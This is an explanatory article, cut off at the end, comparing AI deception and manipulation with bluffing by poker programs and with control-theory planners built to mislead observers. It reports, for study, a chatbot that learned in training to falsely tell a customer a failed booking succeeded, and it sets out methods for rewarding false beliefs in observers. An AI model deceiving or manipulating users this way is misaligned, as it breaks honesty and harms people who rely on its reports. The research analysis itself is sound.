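# How AI systems learn to manipulate and deceive people, and how this differs from bluffing in games

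## Deception, manipulation and bluffing: what the words mean

Some AI systems mislead people, or steer what people do by bypassing their judgement. A few were built to do this, while others learned it in training because misleading someone brought a better score. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies harm from artificial intelligence and how to prevent it, call such behaviour deception or manipulation. When game-playing programs do something that looks much the same, the usual word is bluffing.

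Pluribus, a poker program developed by Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, bluffed human players into folding by betting on weak hands as if they were strong (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, *AI Deception*, 2023). *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot that learned in training to tell a simulated customer that a failed booking had succeeded. Both programs gave false impressions because doing so was rewarded. However, poker players know that any bet may be a bluff, and bluffing still works. The customer did not know that the chatbot might mislead them, and a customer who knew how it behaved would have had no reason to believe it. Whether the two cases are the same phenomenon depends partly on how such systems learn and partly on how one defines deception, manipulation and bluffing.

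### How a program learns to mislead

A system's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and shifts its policy towards actions that earned more reward. The reward may be chips won at poker, clicks on a recommended video or a customer's thumbs-up. Nobody tells the system how to earn it, which makes the method attractive but also causes trouble. As Williams and colleagues observe, a system that maximises a reward has an incentive to influence the source of the reward by any means it can find.

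Poker programs can learn without human teachers. In self-play, a system practises against copies of itself, and in poker the aim is usually to approach a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, a player could reveal an equilibrium strategy beforehand, though not their cards, and lose nothing on average by doing so. One widely used self-play method, counterfactual regret minimization, keeps a tally at every decision point of how much better each alternative action would have done, called regret, and shifts towards the actions with the most regret. Researchers have proved that it converges to an equilibrium in two-player games of this kind, though not in a simplified three-player poker, as *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (2022) recounts. Nobody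 has to explain bluffing to such a program. The strongest ones rely on search and self-play rather than on human explanations alone, as *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) notes of Pluribus and its predecessors.

Unlike a poker program, a chatbot has no winnings to measure its success, so developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the chatbot's answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The ratings are a good proxy for quality only when the raters can check the answers.

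### Deception, with and without a fooled opponent

Philosophers traditionally define deceiving as intentionally causing someone to hold a belief that the deceiver knows or thinks is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* adds two points that matter for machines: an attempt counts as deceiving only if it succeeds, and deceiving does not require a false statement. For example, an academic who books a restaurant table as "Dr." to pass for a wealthy physician has said something true.

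To apply this to a program, we have to decide what its beliefs and purposes are. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a definition from earlier work by Ward and others that defines both in terms of behaviour. A signaller S deceives a target T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the proposition, and S does not believe it. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed it to be false. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it chooses a policy for the sake of that outcome, so that another policy would do just as well if the outcome were certain anyway.

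The paper's worked example is a small war game. The signaller has a 90% chance of being strong and a 10% chance of being weak, and only the signaller knows which it is. It chooses to defend or retreat. The target sees that choice, then attacks or holds back, and scores 1 point for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one. The signaller gets 2 points for avoiding attack and 1 for doing what suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). If the target attacks only signallers that retreat, a weak signaller gets 1 point for retreating honestly and 2 for defending, so the signaller always defends. The target then does best to hold back when it sees a defender, because 90% of defenders are strong. Neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

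All three conditions hold whenever the signaller is weak. The target acts as it would if it saw that the signaller was strong, and it would have attacked if it had seen that the signaller was weak. The signaller knows that it is not strong. It defends only to prevent the attack, since it would retreat and collect 3 if the target were certain not to attack.

This verdict is odd, though, because the target's policy is the best reply to a signaller that always defends, and it already allows for one defender in ten being weak. A target that reasoned in probabilities would assign the correct ones. It holds a "false belief" only in the sense that it made a sensible bet and lost. The formal definition therefore counts bluffs as deception even when they mislead nobody about the odds, and distinguishing such bluffs from the chatbot's lie requires a further criterion.

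### What makes a move a bluff

A bluff is a move, allowed by a game's rules, that represents a stronger position than the player has. Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg (2025), in *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker*, put this into symbols. A player who holds hand $h$ bluffs with action $a$ if

$$s(h) < \mathbb{E}[s(h')] \quad \text{and} \quad u(h,a) > u(h,a_{\text{passive}})$$

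where $s$ is the strength of a hand, $h'$ ranges over the hands that the opponent thinks likely after seeing the action, and $u$ is the expected payoff. In words, the hand is weaker than the opponent would guess on average, and betting pays better than checking or calling. The second condition keeps out plain blunders.

The first condition does not require a naive opponent. Even an opponent who accounts for all the player's known bluffs will overestimate a weak hand, because it is weaker than the average hand the player bets that way. Začiragić and colleagues describe programs' bluffs as a by-product of optimal play. If a player bet only on strong hands, every bet would reveal a strong hand, and opponents would learn to fold.

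### Manipulation and its four features

Persuasion is the broad term for changing what a person believes or does through a message, honest or not. Manipulation is influencing beliefs or actions in ways that bypass a person's judgement. Experts often contrast it with rational persuasion, in which people endorse their new beliefs because of honest argument. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that researchers disagree about where to draw the line between the two.

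*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sets out four features that existing definitions of manipulation combine in different ways: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. It does not settle on one definition.

A system has an incentive to change a person if the change would raise the system's reward in training. To check for this incentive, one can draw a diagram with arrows leading from the system's action to its reward, and see whether any path runs through the person's beliefs, preferences or behaviour. The booking chatbot's reply shapes what the customer believes, which shapes the rating. The poker program's bet shapes the opponent's guess about the cards, which can lead the opponent to fold and the program to win chips. Both systems have an incentive to change a person, so the incentive can't be what separates the two opening cases.

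Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. It is common in manipulation but not essential to it. Some recent work nonetheless bases its whole definition on covertness. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation by AI as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary, because a person who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. This argument seems too quick, because it leaves out nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, the standard counterexamples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). A parent whose teenager nags for a new phone knows exactly what is going on, doesn't welcome it, and remains free to say no. Most people would call the nagging manipulative,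 though it is neither coercion nor persuasion in the respectable sense.

Harm is hard to define. A natural test is whether the person would have been better off had the system not acted, but people also change without any system's help, and someone has to decide which changes count as damage. For example, a program that orders maths exercises to improve learning has an incentive to change what its students believe, and would be useless without that incentive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of the problem by separating harm in the process from harm in the outcome. Bypassing someone's judgement is a process harm whatever the result, while outcome harm depends on whether the attempt works and leaves the person worse off.

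### Why intent is hard to establish, and what can stand in for it

A definition of manipulation that leaves out intent risks including accidents. A system that tries random actions while learning may once happen on one that is covert, harmful and well rewarded, but few people would call that manipulation. Existing tests of intent, as Carroll and colleagues explain, typically depend on whether an action was a good one given the system's own goals and beliefs about the world. But a language model, the program that produces a chatbot's text, has neither in a form that researchers can readily inspect. Its apparent beliefs also change with the wording of the prompt, and it readily plays a role when given a description of a situation. For these reasons, according to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), attributing beliefs and intentions to language models can be much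 harder than attributing them to people or animals.

Behaviour alone can be a poor guide to whether a system is deceptive. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) imagines a system that flips two coins. One decides whether it announces that it will trade on insider information, and the other whether it announces that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the output reads like a plan for a crime and a cover-up, but the system did not produce the cover-up because it would work. Shkolnikov proposes comparing two false statements. Denying a trade that took place protects the gains, while confessing to a trade that never took place gains nothing. If a system tends to produce the first falsehood but not the second, the advantage of misleading someone is probably part of the cause. Poker programs easily meet this standard, since a bluff raises their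 expected winnings. The mechanism is therefore better established for bluffing in poker than for much of what people call deception in chatbots.

Deception can also be defined by its effects. Park and colleagues count as deception any regular pattern of behaviour that produces false beliefs in pursuit of a goal other than the truth, and they leave open whether the system itself has beliefs. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a later survey also called *AI Deception*, ask whether a signal gives the receiver a belief that conflicts with the sender's own, whether the receiver responds reasonably to that belief, and whether the sender stands to benefit. To exclude hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce because they lack information, they look for three signs: the falsehood becomes more likely the more it benefits the sender, it recurs in similar situations, and it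 measurably changes what the receiver does.

A similar reading is based on incentives. It depends on whether the training reward rises when a person's beliefs or choices change in a certain way, and whether the behaviour that causes the change becomes more frequent during training. Someone with access to the training process can check both without a theory of the system's goals. The second check matters because a system may lack the data or capacity to act on an incentive. They also have to examine the whole training set-up, including the data, since a language model can learn manipulation simply by imitating the novels and web pages it was trained on.

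### Where deception and manipulation come apart

Carroll and colleagues and Akbulut and colleagues both treat deception as a special case of manipulation. That fits most of the cases that worry people, but not all conceivable ones. Someone who posts a smiling face under a piece of news that in fact upsets them may leave friends with a false belief and change nothing that the friends do. On the traditional definition this is deception, and no choice has been steered anywhere. (On the formal definition it is not deception, because there is no decision to cause and no behaviour from which to read the belief.)

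People can manipulate others by saying only true things. Someone might stop a friend from boarding a plane just by mentioning real recent crashes. This is also deception if the friend comes away with a false idea of the danger, but it is only manipulation if the friend knows the odds and stays home out of fear.

### Five questions for comparing cases

Because definitions overlap and intent is so often out of reach, it helps to compare cases on points that one can check.

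1. Who or what is the target? It may be a person, but also another program, a simulated customer, or a statistical model of human choices that stands in for people during training. What works on the stand-in may fail on people.
2. What does the training reward? Chips, clicks and ratings reward misleading behaviour only indirectly. Some designers reward an observer's wrong guess, which amounts to asking for deception outright.
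3. What does the system know about the target? An equilibrium strategy needs no data about the opponent. Other methods depend on a record of how people behave, and may stop working once people catch on.
4. Did the target agree to be misled? Poker players accept bluffs when they sit down, whether or not that keeps a bluff from being a lie or a wrong. Customers accept nothing of the sort. Volunteers in an experiment fall somewhere between, since they agree to take part without knowing what the chatbot is after.
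5. How do the researchers measure success? They can count attempts, changed beliefs or changed behaviour, and these need not move together. In experiments with 10,101 people, Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of a chatbot's manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether it succeeded in changing what people believed or did.

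## Poker programs: bluffing against an opponent who expects it

A poker player can know exactly how often an opponent bluffs and still gain nothing from it. Kuhn poker, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1950, is the smallest game that shows why, and it can be solved with fractions.

The deck has a jack, a queen and a king, with the king highest. Two players each put one chip into the pot (the ante) and take one card, and the third card stays face down. The first player may bet one more chip or check (pass without betting). After a bet, the second player can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the chip, and then the higher card wins. After a check, the second player can also check, and the higher card wins, or bet, and then the first player must call or fold.

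### Why anyone bets a jack

In one of Kuhn poker's many Nash equilibria, the first player always bets a king, always checks a queen, and bets a jack one time in three. The bet with the jack is a pure bluff, because a jack can't win if the opponent calls.

Suppose the opponent holds the queen and sees a bet. The bettor must have the jack or the king, and the deal makes these equally likely. But kings always bet and jacks bet only a third of the time, so

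$$P(\text{jack} \mid \text{bet}) = \frac{1/3}{1 + 1/3} = \frac{1}{4}.$$

If the chance that the bettor holds a jack is exactly one in four, calling wins 2 chips against a jack and loses 2 against a king, for an average of ¼ × 2 − ¾ × 2 = −1. Folding also loses 1 chip, the ante, so the opponent does equally well either way. At the equilibrium, the opponent calls with a queen one time in three.

Against an opponent who plays the equilibrium strategy, a player with the jack does no better on average by bluffing than by checking. If the player bluffs, an opponent with the king calls, and the bluffer loses 2 chips. An opponent with the queen calls a third of the time and folds the rest, so the bluffer averages ⅓ × (−2) + ⅔ × 1 = 0. The two cases are equally likely, so bluffing loses 1 chip on average. Checking also loses 1 chip, because an opponent with the queen checks and wins, while an opponent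 with the king bets and the player with the jack folds.

The first player bluffs with a jack to win more with a king. If they never bet a jack, the opponent would learn to fold every queen, and betting a king would win only the ante. Because some bets are bluffs, an opponent with a queen sometimes calls, which raises the king's average winnings against a queen from 1 chip to 1⅓. The table shows what the first player earns per hand at three bluffing rates, if the rest of their strategy stays the same and the opponent makes the best possible reply.

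| How often the first player bets a jack | Opponent's best play with a queen, facing a bet | First player's average result, in chips |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Fold | −2/18 |
| One time in three | Calling and folding do equally well | −1/18 |
| Always | Call | −5/18 |

(The first player loses slightly even at the equilibrium, because acting first is a disadvantage in this game. There is also an equilibrium in which the first player never bets at all, and only the second player bluffs.)

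Both players in this game have accurate beliefs about the odds. The opponent thinks that a player who bets has a jack one time in four, and over many hands this is correct. The opponent doesn't know which card the bettor holds, as the rules intend, and the bluffs keep the bets from revealing it.

The arithmetic also shows a flaw in the definition of bluffing from Začiragić and colleagues, which requires a bet to earn strictly more than checking. At equilibrium, betting a jack earns exactly the same as checking it, so the definition excludes a textbook bluff. Replacing "more" with "at least as much" would fix this. More generally, the gain from bluffing comes from the policy of betting some jacks and may not show up in each single bet.

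### How a program arrives at a bluff

Counterfactual regret minimization, the self-play method behind the strongest poker programs of the 2010s, can find such a policy without any concept of bluffing. Kuhn poker is small enough to follow its first steps by hand. (The sums below update both players together and average over all the cards. Large programs usually update one player at a time and sample the cards.)

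On the first pass, both players choose at random. If the first player has a jack, betting loses half a chip on average, because the opponent folds half the time, even with a king. Checking loses 1.25 chips on average, because the first player sometimes calls a bet with the jack. The average over the two actions is −0.875. The program subtracts this average from each action's value and adds the difference to a running total called the regret. Betting now has a regret of +0.375 and checking −0.375. Under the standard rule, the program chooses each action in proportion to its positive regret, so on the second pass it bets every jack.

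The program's opponent has been learning too. Against random play, calling with a queen or a king beats folding, so on the second pass the opponent always calls with either card. Betting with a jack now loses 2 chips, while checking and then folding loses only 1. The regret for checking rises by 1 to 0.625, the regret for betting stays at 0.375, and on the third pass the program bets 37.5% of its jacks. This rate is already close to a third by coincidence, and it keeps changing for many passes. Only the average strategy over all passes is sure to approach an equilibrium.

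Because the program controls every seat, the method can examine actions that no player took. To find out what a bet would have earned, the program looks up how its other copy would have responded.

Real poker is too big for this method, since two-player Texas hold'em without a betting limit has about $10^{161}$ decision points. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018) describes how their program Libratus dealt with this. It first built a smaller version of the game, which allowed only certain bet sizes and treated similar hands as identical. In the last betting round, grouping similar hands reduced 2.4 billion possible hands to 1.25 million groups. Self-play on the smaller game produced a rough plan for the whole game, which Brown and Sandholm call the blueprint. During a match, once a hand reached the third of the four betting rounds, Libratus recalculated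 its strategy for the rest of the hand in finer detail.

This kind of search is harder in poker than in chess, where a good move is good however often a player makes it. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), Brown and Sandholm's paper on Pluribus, illustrates the difficulty with rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks each option a third of the time, always playing rock does as well as anything else, so a simple search might settle on it. But an opponent who noticed would switch to paper. Pluribus therefore lets every player in its search finish the hand using either the blueprint or one of three versions of it that lean towards folding, calling or raising, so that an unbalanced plan does badly against at least one of the four.

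Pluribus also works out what it would do with every hand it could be holding before it plays the action for the hand it has. This is how it decides when to bluff, since a plan that bets strong hands has to bet some weaker ones too, as the first player in Kuhn poker has to bet some jacks.

### Professionals who had time to find a weakness

In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands against four specialists in the two-player game over 20 days. The professionals shared a prize pool of $200,000, and most of the money depended on how well they did. Libratus won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, with a p-value of 0.0002. (The big blind is a forced bet that one player makes before the deal, and it serves as the unit for winnings.)

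The match came close to testing whether a bluffing strategy still works when opponents can see how it bluffs. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview in which Brown recalls that the team gave the professionals a log at the end of each day, listing the cards Libratus had held in every hand. Ordinarily, players see an opponent's cards only if a hand goes to a showdown. These four could check which bets had been bluffs, for thousands of hands a day, and they still lost. However, the logs showed only a sample of the strategy, and Libratus may have had weaknesses that 20 days weren't enough to find.

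Libratus often made overbets, which are bets far larger than the pot. Brown remembers professionals with the second-best possible hand thinking for five minutes about whether it was bluffing. Good players had mostly avoided overbets because they associated them with bad players, and this may have left the professionals less prepared for them. But Libratus had no data on what humans expect. It found overbets by playing itself, and they are useful against any opponent who has to guess whether a huge bet is a bluff. Dharna and colleagues' conclusion that a strong enough program will exploit patterns in human expectations as readily as patterns in the game therefore seems wrong as a description of Libratus.

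Brown and Sandholm write that "to a first approximation" Libratus did not exploit its opponents, because trying to do so would have opened it to exploitation. The one kind of data it did use about them was their opening bet sizes. Each night it picked sizes that the professionals had used often and that its blueprint handled poorly, and computed better replies. Most of these replies would work against anyone. A few assumed that the opponent favoured a particular bet size, and Libratus used those only against a player who did bet that size most of the time. Brown and Sandholm admit that this is riskier and could even count as exploitative.

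According to the paper, Pluribus, the six-player successor, "plays a fixed strategy that does not adapt" to what its opponents tend to do. Its blueprint strategy took eight days to compute on a single 64-core server and cost about $144 in rented computing.

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two formats. In the first, one copy of the program played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13 who had each won more than a million dollars at poker. Each player kept the same alias throughout, so the humans could study Pluribus's tendencies, though it did not adapt to theirs. Pluribus won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. In the second format, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program, and Pluribus won 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 1.5. Facebook (2019)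 reported a further 5,000 hands played by Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best player at this game. He lost 0.5 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 1.0, a result statistically indistinguishable from breaking even.

These figures are adjusted for luck, and the adjustment is disputed. Paterson and Sanders (2025), in *Playing the Player*, point out that Pluribus lost chips to the professionals before the adjustment, and argue that the adjusted score measures how closely Pluribus followed its own version of perfect play. Facebook explains more convincingly that the method subtracts an estimate of good luck, such as being dealt a strong hand, which reduces noise without favouring either side. Professionals often lose chips across 10,000 hands through bad luck alone, so an unadjusted loss is weak evidence of poor play. Still, the main result is slightly less than two standard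 errors above zero. The evidence that Pluribus beat strong professionals is decent, but weaker than the evidence for Libratus.

The theory behind Pluribus is weaker too. With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy can lose, and regret minimization doesn't necessarily reach an equilibrium. So there is no proof that Pluribus's bluffs are safe against an opponent who understands them. But its results held steady over the 12 days, which suggests that the professionals didn't find a weakness.

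### Playing the opponent instead of the equilibrium

Equilibrium play wins less than it could against a bad opponent. Suppose that in Kuhn poker the opponent never calls a bet with a queen. Betting with a jack then wins 1 chip against a queen and loses 2 against a king, an average loss of half a chip. Checking would lose 1 chip, so the best reply is to bluff with every jack. But if the opponent notices and starts calling with every queen, each of those bluffs loses 2 chips. This is called exploitative play, and it does better than equilibrium play against a particular opponent but worse if that opponent adjusts.

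Programs of this kind are older than Libratus. Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012), in *Bayes' Bluff*, a paper first presented in 2005, call equilibrium play pessimistic, because it assumes a perfect opponent, and set out to learn the opponent's actual strategy during a match. They begin with a prior, a guess about how common different strategies are, and update it after every hand by Bayes' rule:

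$$P(\beta \mid O) \propto P(\beta) \prod_{H \in O} P(H \mid \beta)$$

Here $\beta$ is a possible strategy for the opponent, $O$ is the set of hands so far, and $P(H \mid \beta)$ is the chance that hand $H$ would have gone as it did if the opponent were using $\beta$. When a hand ends in a fold and the opponent's cards stay hidden, the program adds up the chances for every set of cards they might have held. It then plays a best reply, either to the whole distribution over strategies or to one likely strategy drawn from it.

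For Texas hold'em, a poker expert described each possible opponent with ten numbers. One is how often the opponent bluffs, as a fraction of the equilibrium rate, and another is how often they play a strong hand weakly to set a trap. Five of the ten describe what the opponent believes about the program's play.

Southey and colleagues tested the method in 200-hand matches. In Leduc hold'em, a small research version of poker with six cards, their programs won more than an equilibrium player did against opponents drawn at random from the prior, the programs' initial guess about the range of opponents. Two of the three versions settled on a winning rate within about ten hands. Southey and colleagues acknowledge that this was an easy test because the guess was exactly right. In Texas hold'em, the method did about as well as an existing program that simply counted frequencies.

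That older program could come to believe that its opponent always had a winning hand. It would then fold in certain situations and so never see the cards that would have corrected the mistake. Unlike the holder of the queen in Kuhn poker, this player has a false belief, and an opponent who understood the flaw could deliberately induce that belief. Southey and colleagues didn't attempt this. They assumed that opponents never change, and wrote that modelling opponents who learn, "and effectively deceiving them", was hard even in very small games.

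Patrick, the program that Paterson and Sanders describe, played exploitatively against real opponents. In early 2023 it played 64,267 hands for real money on a poker site, at the lowest stakes (blinds of one and two cents), against 7,159 people. It raised repeatedly against players who folded too often and bet modest hands for value against those who called too often. It won 13.8 big blinds per 100 hands before the site's fees and 3.7 after fees and rebates. The average player at those tables lost 13.0 after fees. Paterson and Sanders put the margin of error at about 2 in either direction.

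The developers take this as support for exploiting people rather than being unexploitable. The result shows that a program can make money this way against casual players, but it can't show which approach is better, because no equilibrium program played at the same tables. The paper is also the developers' own account, and it gets some history wrong, such as giving the length of the Libratus match as 10,000 hands.

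Patrick is also a harder case for the idea that poker players agree to be misled. The paper's ethical safeguards are low stakes and public records of the hands, and they don't include telling opponents that they were playing a program. People who sit down at an online table accept that others will bluff and study their habits, but it is less clear that they accept this from a machine. A Libratus bluff would work on Libratus itself, but some of Patrick's profit came from mistakes that its opponents would presumably have stopped making if they had seen what it was doing. In that respect, Patrick is more like the adversaries that researchers fit to records of human choices outside poker than like an equilibrium player.

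### Counting bluffs

Most studies of poker programs report winnings but little about bluffing. Začiragić and colleagues tried to count bluffs directly, in a version of Leduc hold'em with a full 52-card deck. They trained two programs against each other for 100,000 games and then recorded another 100,000. One program used counterfactual regret minimization. The other was a deep Q-network, which learns by trial and error to estimate the long-run payoff of each action.

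Začiragić and colleagues used two detectors to identify bluffs. The simpler one counts any raise with a card below a ten and no pair as a bluff, and counts the bluff as successful if the opponent folds at once. The other compares a player's hand with the hands players usually hold when they make the same move. Both programs bluffed, but the regret-based one did so more often. Its bluffs succeeded 36% or 37% of the time, depending on the detector, compared with 34% or 39% for the Q-network. The researchers take the similar rates as a sign that bluffing comes from the game rather than the algorithm.

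That is probably true, and the Kuhn arithmetic supports it, but this experiment adds only a little evidence. The simple detector counts too many raises as bluffs. Eight of the thirteen ranks are below a ten, and a nine beats more than half of the other ranks, so raising with a nine before the shared card appears may not be a bluff. The regret-based program's "bluffs" were most common with sevens, eights and nines. Each program had also learned how often to fold by playing the other, so their success rates aren't independent. Neither had reached an equilibrium, as the paper notes, and no humans took part.

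Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about bluffing before they play a hand. In the largest test, *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had ten models play 900,000 hands of two-player hold'em. Each model had instructions to play the equilibrium by default and to depart from it only to exploit an opponent. After every hand, both players saw each other's cards, so a model could learn which bets had been bluffs. GPT-5.2 won the most, 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands, and GPT-5 mini lost the most, 94.9.

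The paper's figures on playing style show why winnings don't measure bluffing. When first to act before the shared cards were dealt, GPT-5.2 raised 92% of the time and GPT-5 mini 98%. Raising that often means raising with many weak hands, so the best and worst models both did so. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues list deception as a main demand of Werewolf, a game of hidden roles and conversation, but for poker they list belief updating and risk.

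*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) scores language models by their luck-adjusted winnings over 5,000 hands against a strong poker program. *PokerSkill* (2026) uses the same opponent to test models that receive written poker advice as they play. Its control follows the advice mechanically, without a language model. Such a control would matter for any claim about bluffing, since a model may bluff because the advice recommends it. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) includes a November 2026 ranking of 28 models at two-player poker, which lists each model's rating, the amount of text it generated and its cost.

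Some evidence suggests that earlier language models were bad at expecting bluffs. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) had OpenAI models play Liar's Poker, in which players bid on how often a digit appears across everyone's hidden numbers and can bluff by bidding higher than they believe the count to be. According to the paper, the models calculate probabilities for the digits they can't see and "generally assume no bluffing". A program trained by reinforcement learning won 55% of 1,000 hands against o3, one of these models. The finding may not hold for newer models.

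*Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) measures bluffing among seven language models that played 1,000 hands at one table. The study counts a bluff attempt whenever a model bets or raises after the first shared cards with less than a 35% chance of winning. Because a model might also do this when it overrates its hand, a separate language model judges whether the player's written reasoning shows awareness that the hand was weak. The final score combines how often opponents folded, how often the judge found this awareness, whether the shared cards suited a bluff, and how often the player called with weak hands relative to how often it bluffed.

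Grok 4 had the top score, 0.83 out of 1, based on six bluffs, four of which worked. If one more opponent had called, the score would have dropped to about 0.76. Singla and colleagues require at least 20 attempts for full confidence in a score. The score's fourth component is also odd because it rises as a model bluffs less, so even a model that never bluffs gets some credit for bluffing. The paper says the judge comes from a model family outside the contest, but its appendix lists the judge as GPT-5.4 mini, and GPT-5.4 was one of the players.

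Even a neutral judge could only establish that the model's text mentioned a weak hand. A player may knowingly bet a weak hand hoping that the next card improves it, without much caring whether anyone folds. Telling that apart from a bluff would require changing how likely the opponent is to fold and seeing whether the model still bets.

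## Planning algorithms that mislead an observer

A poker program that learns by self-play bluffs without being told to, because bluffing wins chips. In control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and other systems, some researchers design deception deliberately. They model how an observer's beliefs change with each move, reward the machine for acting while those beliefs are wrong, and compute the best plan. They usually study deceptive path planning, in which a vehicle has to reach one of several possible destinations while an observer tries to guess which. Their examples include cash trucks, delivery drones and troop movements.

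### Rewarding a false belief

An ordinary planner's reward depends on where the machine is and what it does. Ornik and Topcu (2018), in *Deception in Optimal Control*, added what the observer thinks. Their belief-induced reward has the form

$$L(s, B, a, t)$$

where $s$ is the machine's state, $B$ the observer's belief, $a$ the action and $t$ the time. The best deceptive strategy is the one that collects the most of this reward over the whole run.

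In the main example, a robber moves around a grid with three banks and wants to rob one of them. The cops see every move but don't know which bank is the target. For each time step at the target, the robber gains 10 points if the cops suspect a different bank and loses 10 if they suspect the right one. Time spent anywhere else earns nothing. The cops follow a fixed rule. After each move, they keep their current suspicion with a probability of 90%. Otherwise they pick at random among the banks that the robber has just moved closer to or is standing in. If there are none, their suspicion stays the same.

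A plan based on position alone can't solve this problem, because the same square is worth 10 or −10 depending on what the cops believe. Each move also changes both the robber's position and, possibly, the cops' suspicion. Ornik and Topcu therefore treat each combination of position and belief as a single state. The next combination depends only on the current one and the action, so standard methods apply. One can start at the last time step and work backwards, giving each combination a value:

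$$V_t(s,B) = \max_a \Big[ L(s,B,a) + \sum_{B'} P(B' \mid s,B,a)\, V_{t+1}(s',B') \Big]$$

Here $s'$ is the square that action $a$ leads to. The reward in this example doesn't depend on the time, so $t$ drops out of $L$. A move is worth its immediate reward plus the average value of the situations it may lead to. A step towards the wrong bank earns nothing now, but it can be the best move if it makes a profitable false belief more likely. Planning this way makes the problem larger. In a second example, the observer may believe that the machine is on any square of a 5 × 5 grid, which makes 25 × 25 = 625 combinations of actual and believed positions.

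The optimal robber goes to the target and stays until the cops realize which bank it is targeting. It then walks towards another bank until they change their minds, and returns to the target. Over a long run, this earns about 3.9 points per step, while a robber that went to the target and stayed there would eventually lose nearly 10 per step. The feint came out of the calculation and was not programmed by anyone. It works repeatedly only because the cops have no memory of earlier feints. Ornik and Topcu acknowledge that such an observer is easy to trick.

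### Hiding the true goal and suggesting a false one

The cops suspect one bank at a time, but a real observer may be unsure which goal is the true one. In *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021) model an observer who assigns a probability to each goal. They assume that people expect others to move fairly efficiently, so a move that would be a long detour on the way to some goal counts as evidence against that goal. When chance plays no part in the movement, the observer considers a path with total cost $C$ likely in proportion to $e^{-C/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ sets how much inefficiency the observer expects. If $\alpha$ is close to zero, the observer expects only shortest paths. If it is very large, the observer expects aimless wandering and learns nothing from any move, so the planner can't mislead the observer and takes the shortest route.

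The planner can mislead through ambiguity, which hides the true goal by keeping the probabilities of all the goals as close together as possible, or through exaggeration, which suggests a false goal by making a decoy look much more likely than the true one.

A small grid shows the difference. A traveller starts at (0,0) and wants to reach A at (−2,4), while B at (2,4) is a decoy. The traveller moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, so both goals are 6 steps away. The observer initially considers them equally likely. *Deceptive Path Planning* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple version of the efficiency rule, which weights each goal by $e^{-d}$. If the traveller went directly to that goal from now on, the whole trip would be $d$ steps longer than the shortest trip from the start.

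Suppose the traveller first goes right to (2,0). It has taken 2 steps and is 8 away from A, so a trip to A would take 10 steps, 4 more than necessary. A trip to B would still take 6. The probability of A is therefore

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{-4}}{e^{-4} + e^{0}} \approx 2\%.$$

The table follows two complete routes to A.

| Steps taken | Up first: position | Probability of A | Right first: position | Probability of A |
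|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0,1) | 50% | (1,0) | 12% |
| 2 | (0,2) | 50% | (2,0) | 2% |
| 4 | (0,4) | 50% | (2,2) | 2% |
| 5 | (−1,4) | 88% | (2,3) | 2% |
| 6 | arrives at A | | (1,3) | 12% |
| 7 | | | (0,3) | 50% |
| 8 | | | (−1,3) | 88% |
| 9 | | | (−2,3) | 98% |
| 10 | | | arrives at A | |

Going up first adds no steps and hides the goal for two thirds of the trip. The observer never forms a false belief, so this isn't deception on the traditional definition. Going right first creates a strong false belief, but the trip takes 10 steps instead of 6.

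Whether a planner can take a detour to mislead an observer depends on the task. Savas and colleagues planned trips through a model of Manhattan's streets, using real traffic speeds. When the vehicle needed an 80% chance of arriving within 30 minutes, the planner chose the shortest route. With 40 minutes available, it chose a route that first went towards the decoy.

### Deceptive reinforcement learning and the price of deceiving

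Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, applied these ideas to agents trained by reinforcement learning. Their method is designed to hide the agent's reward function, which in their path-planning tests amounts to its destination. The agent first trains on the real goal and several bogus ones, learning how valuable each action is for reaching each goal. The deception comes from a fixed rule that then combines these values, since trial and error teaches the agent only how to reach the goals.

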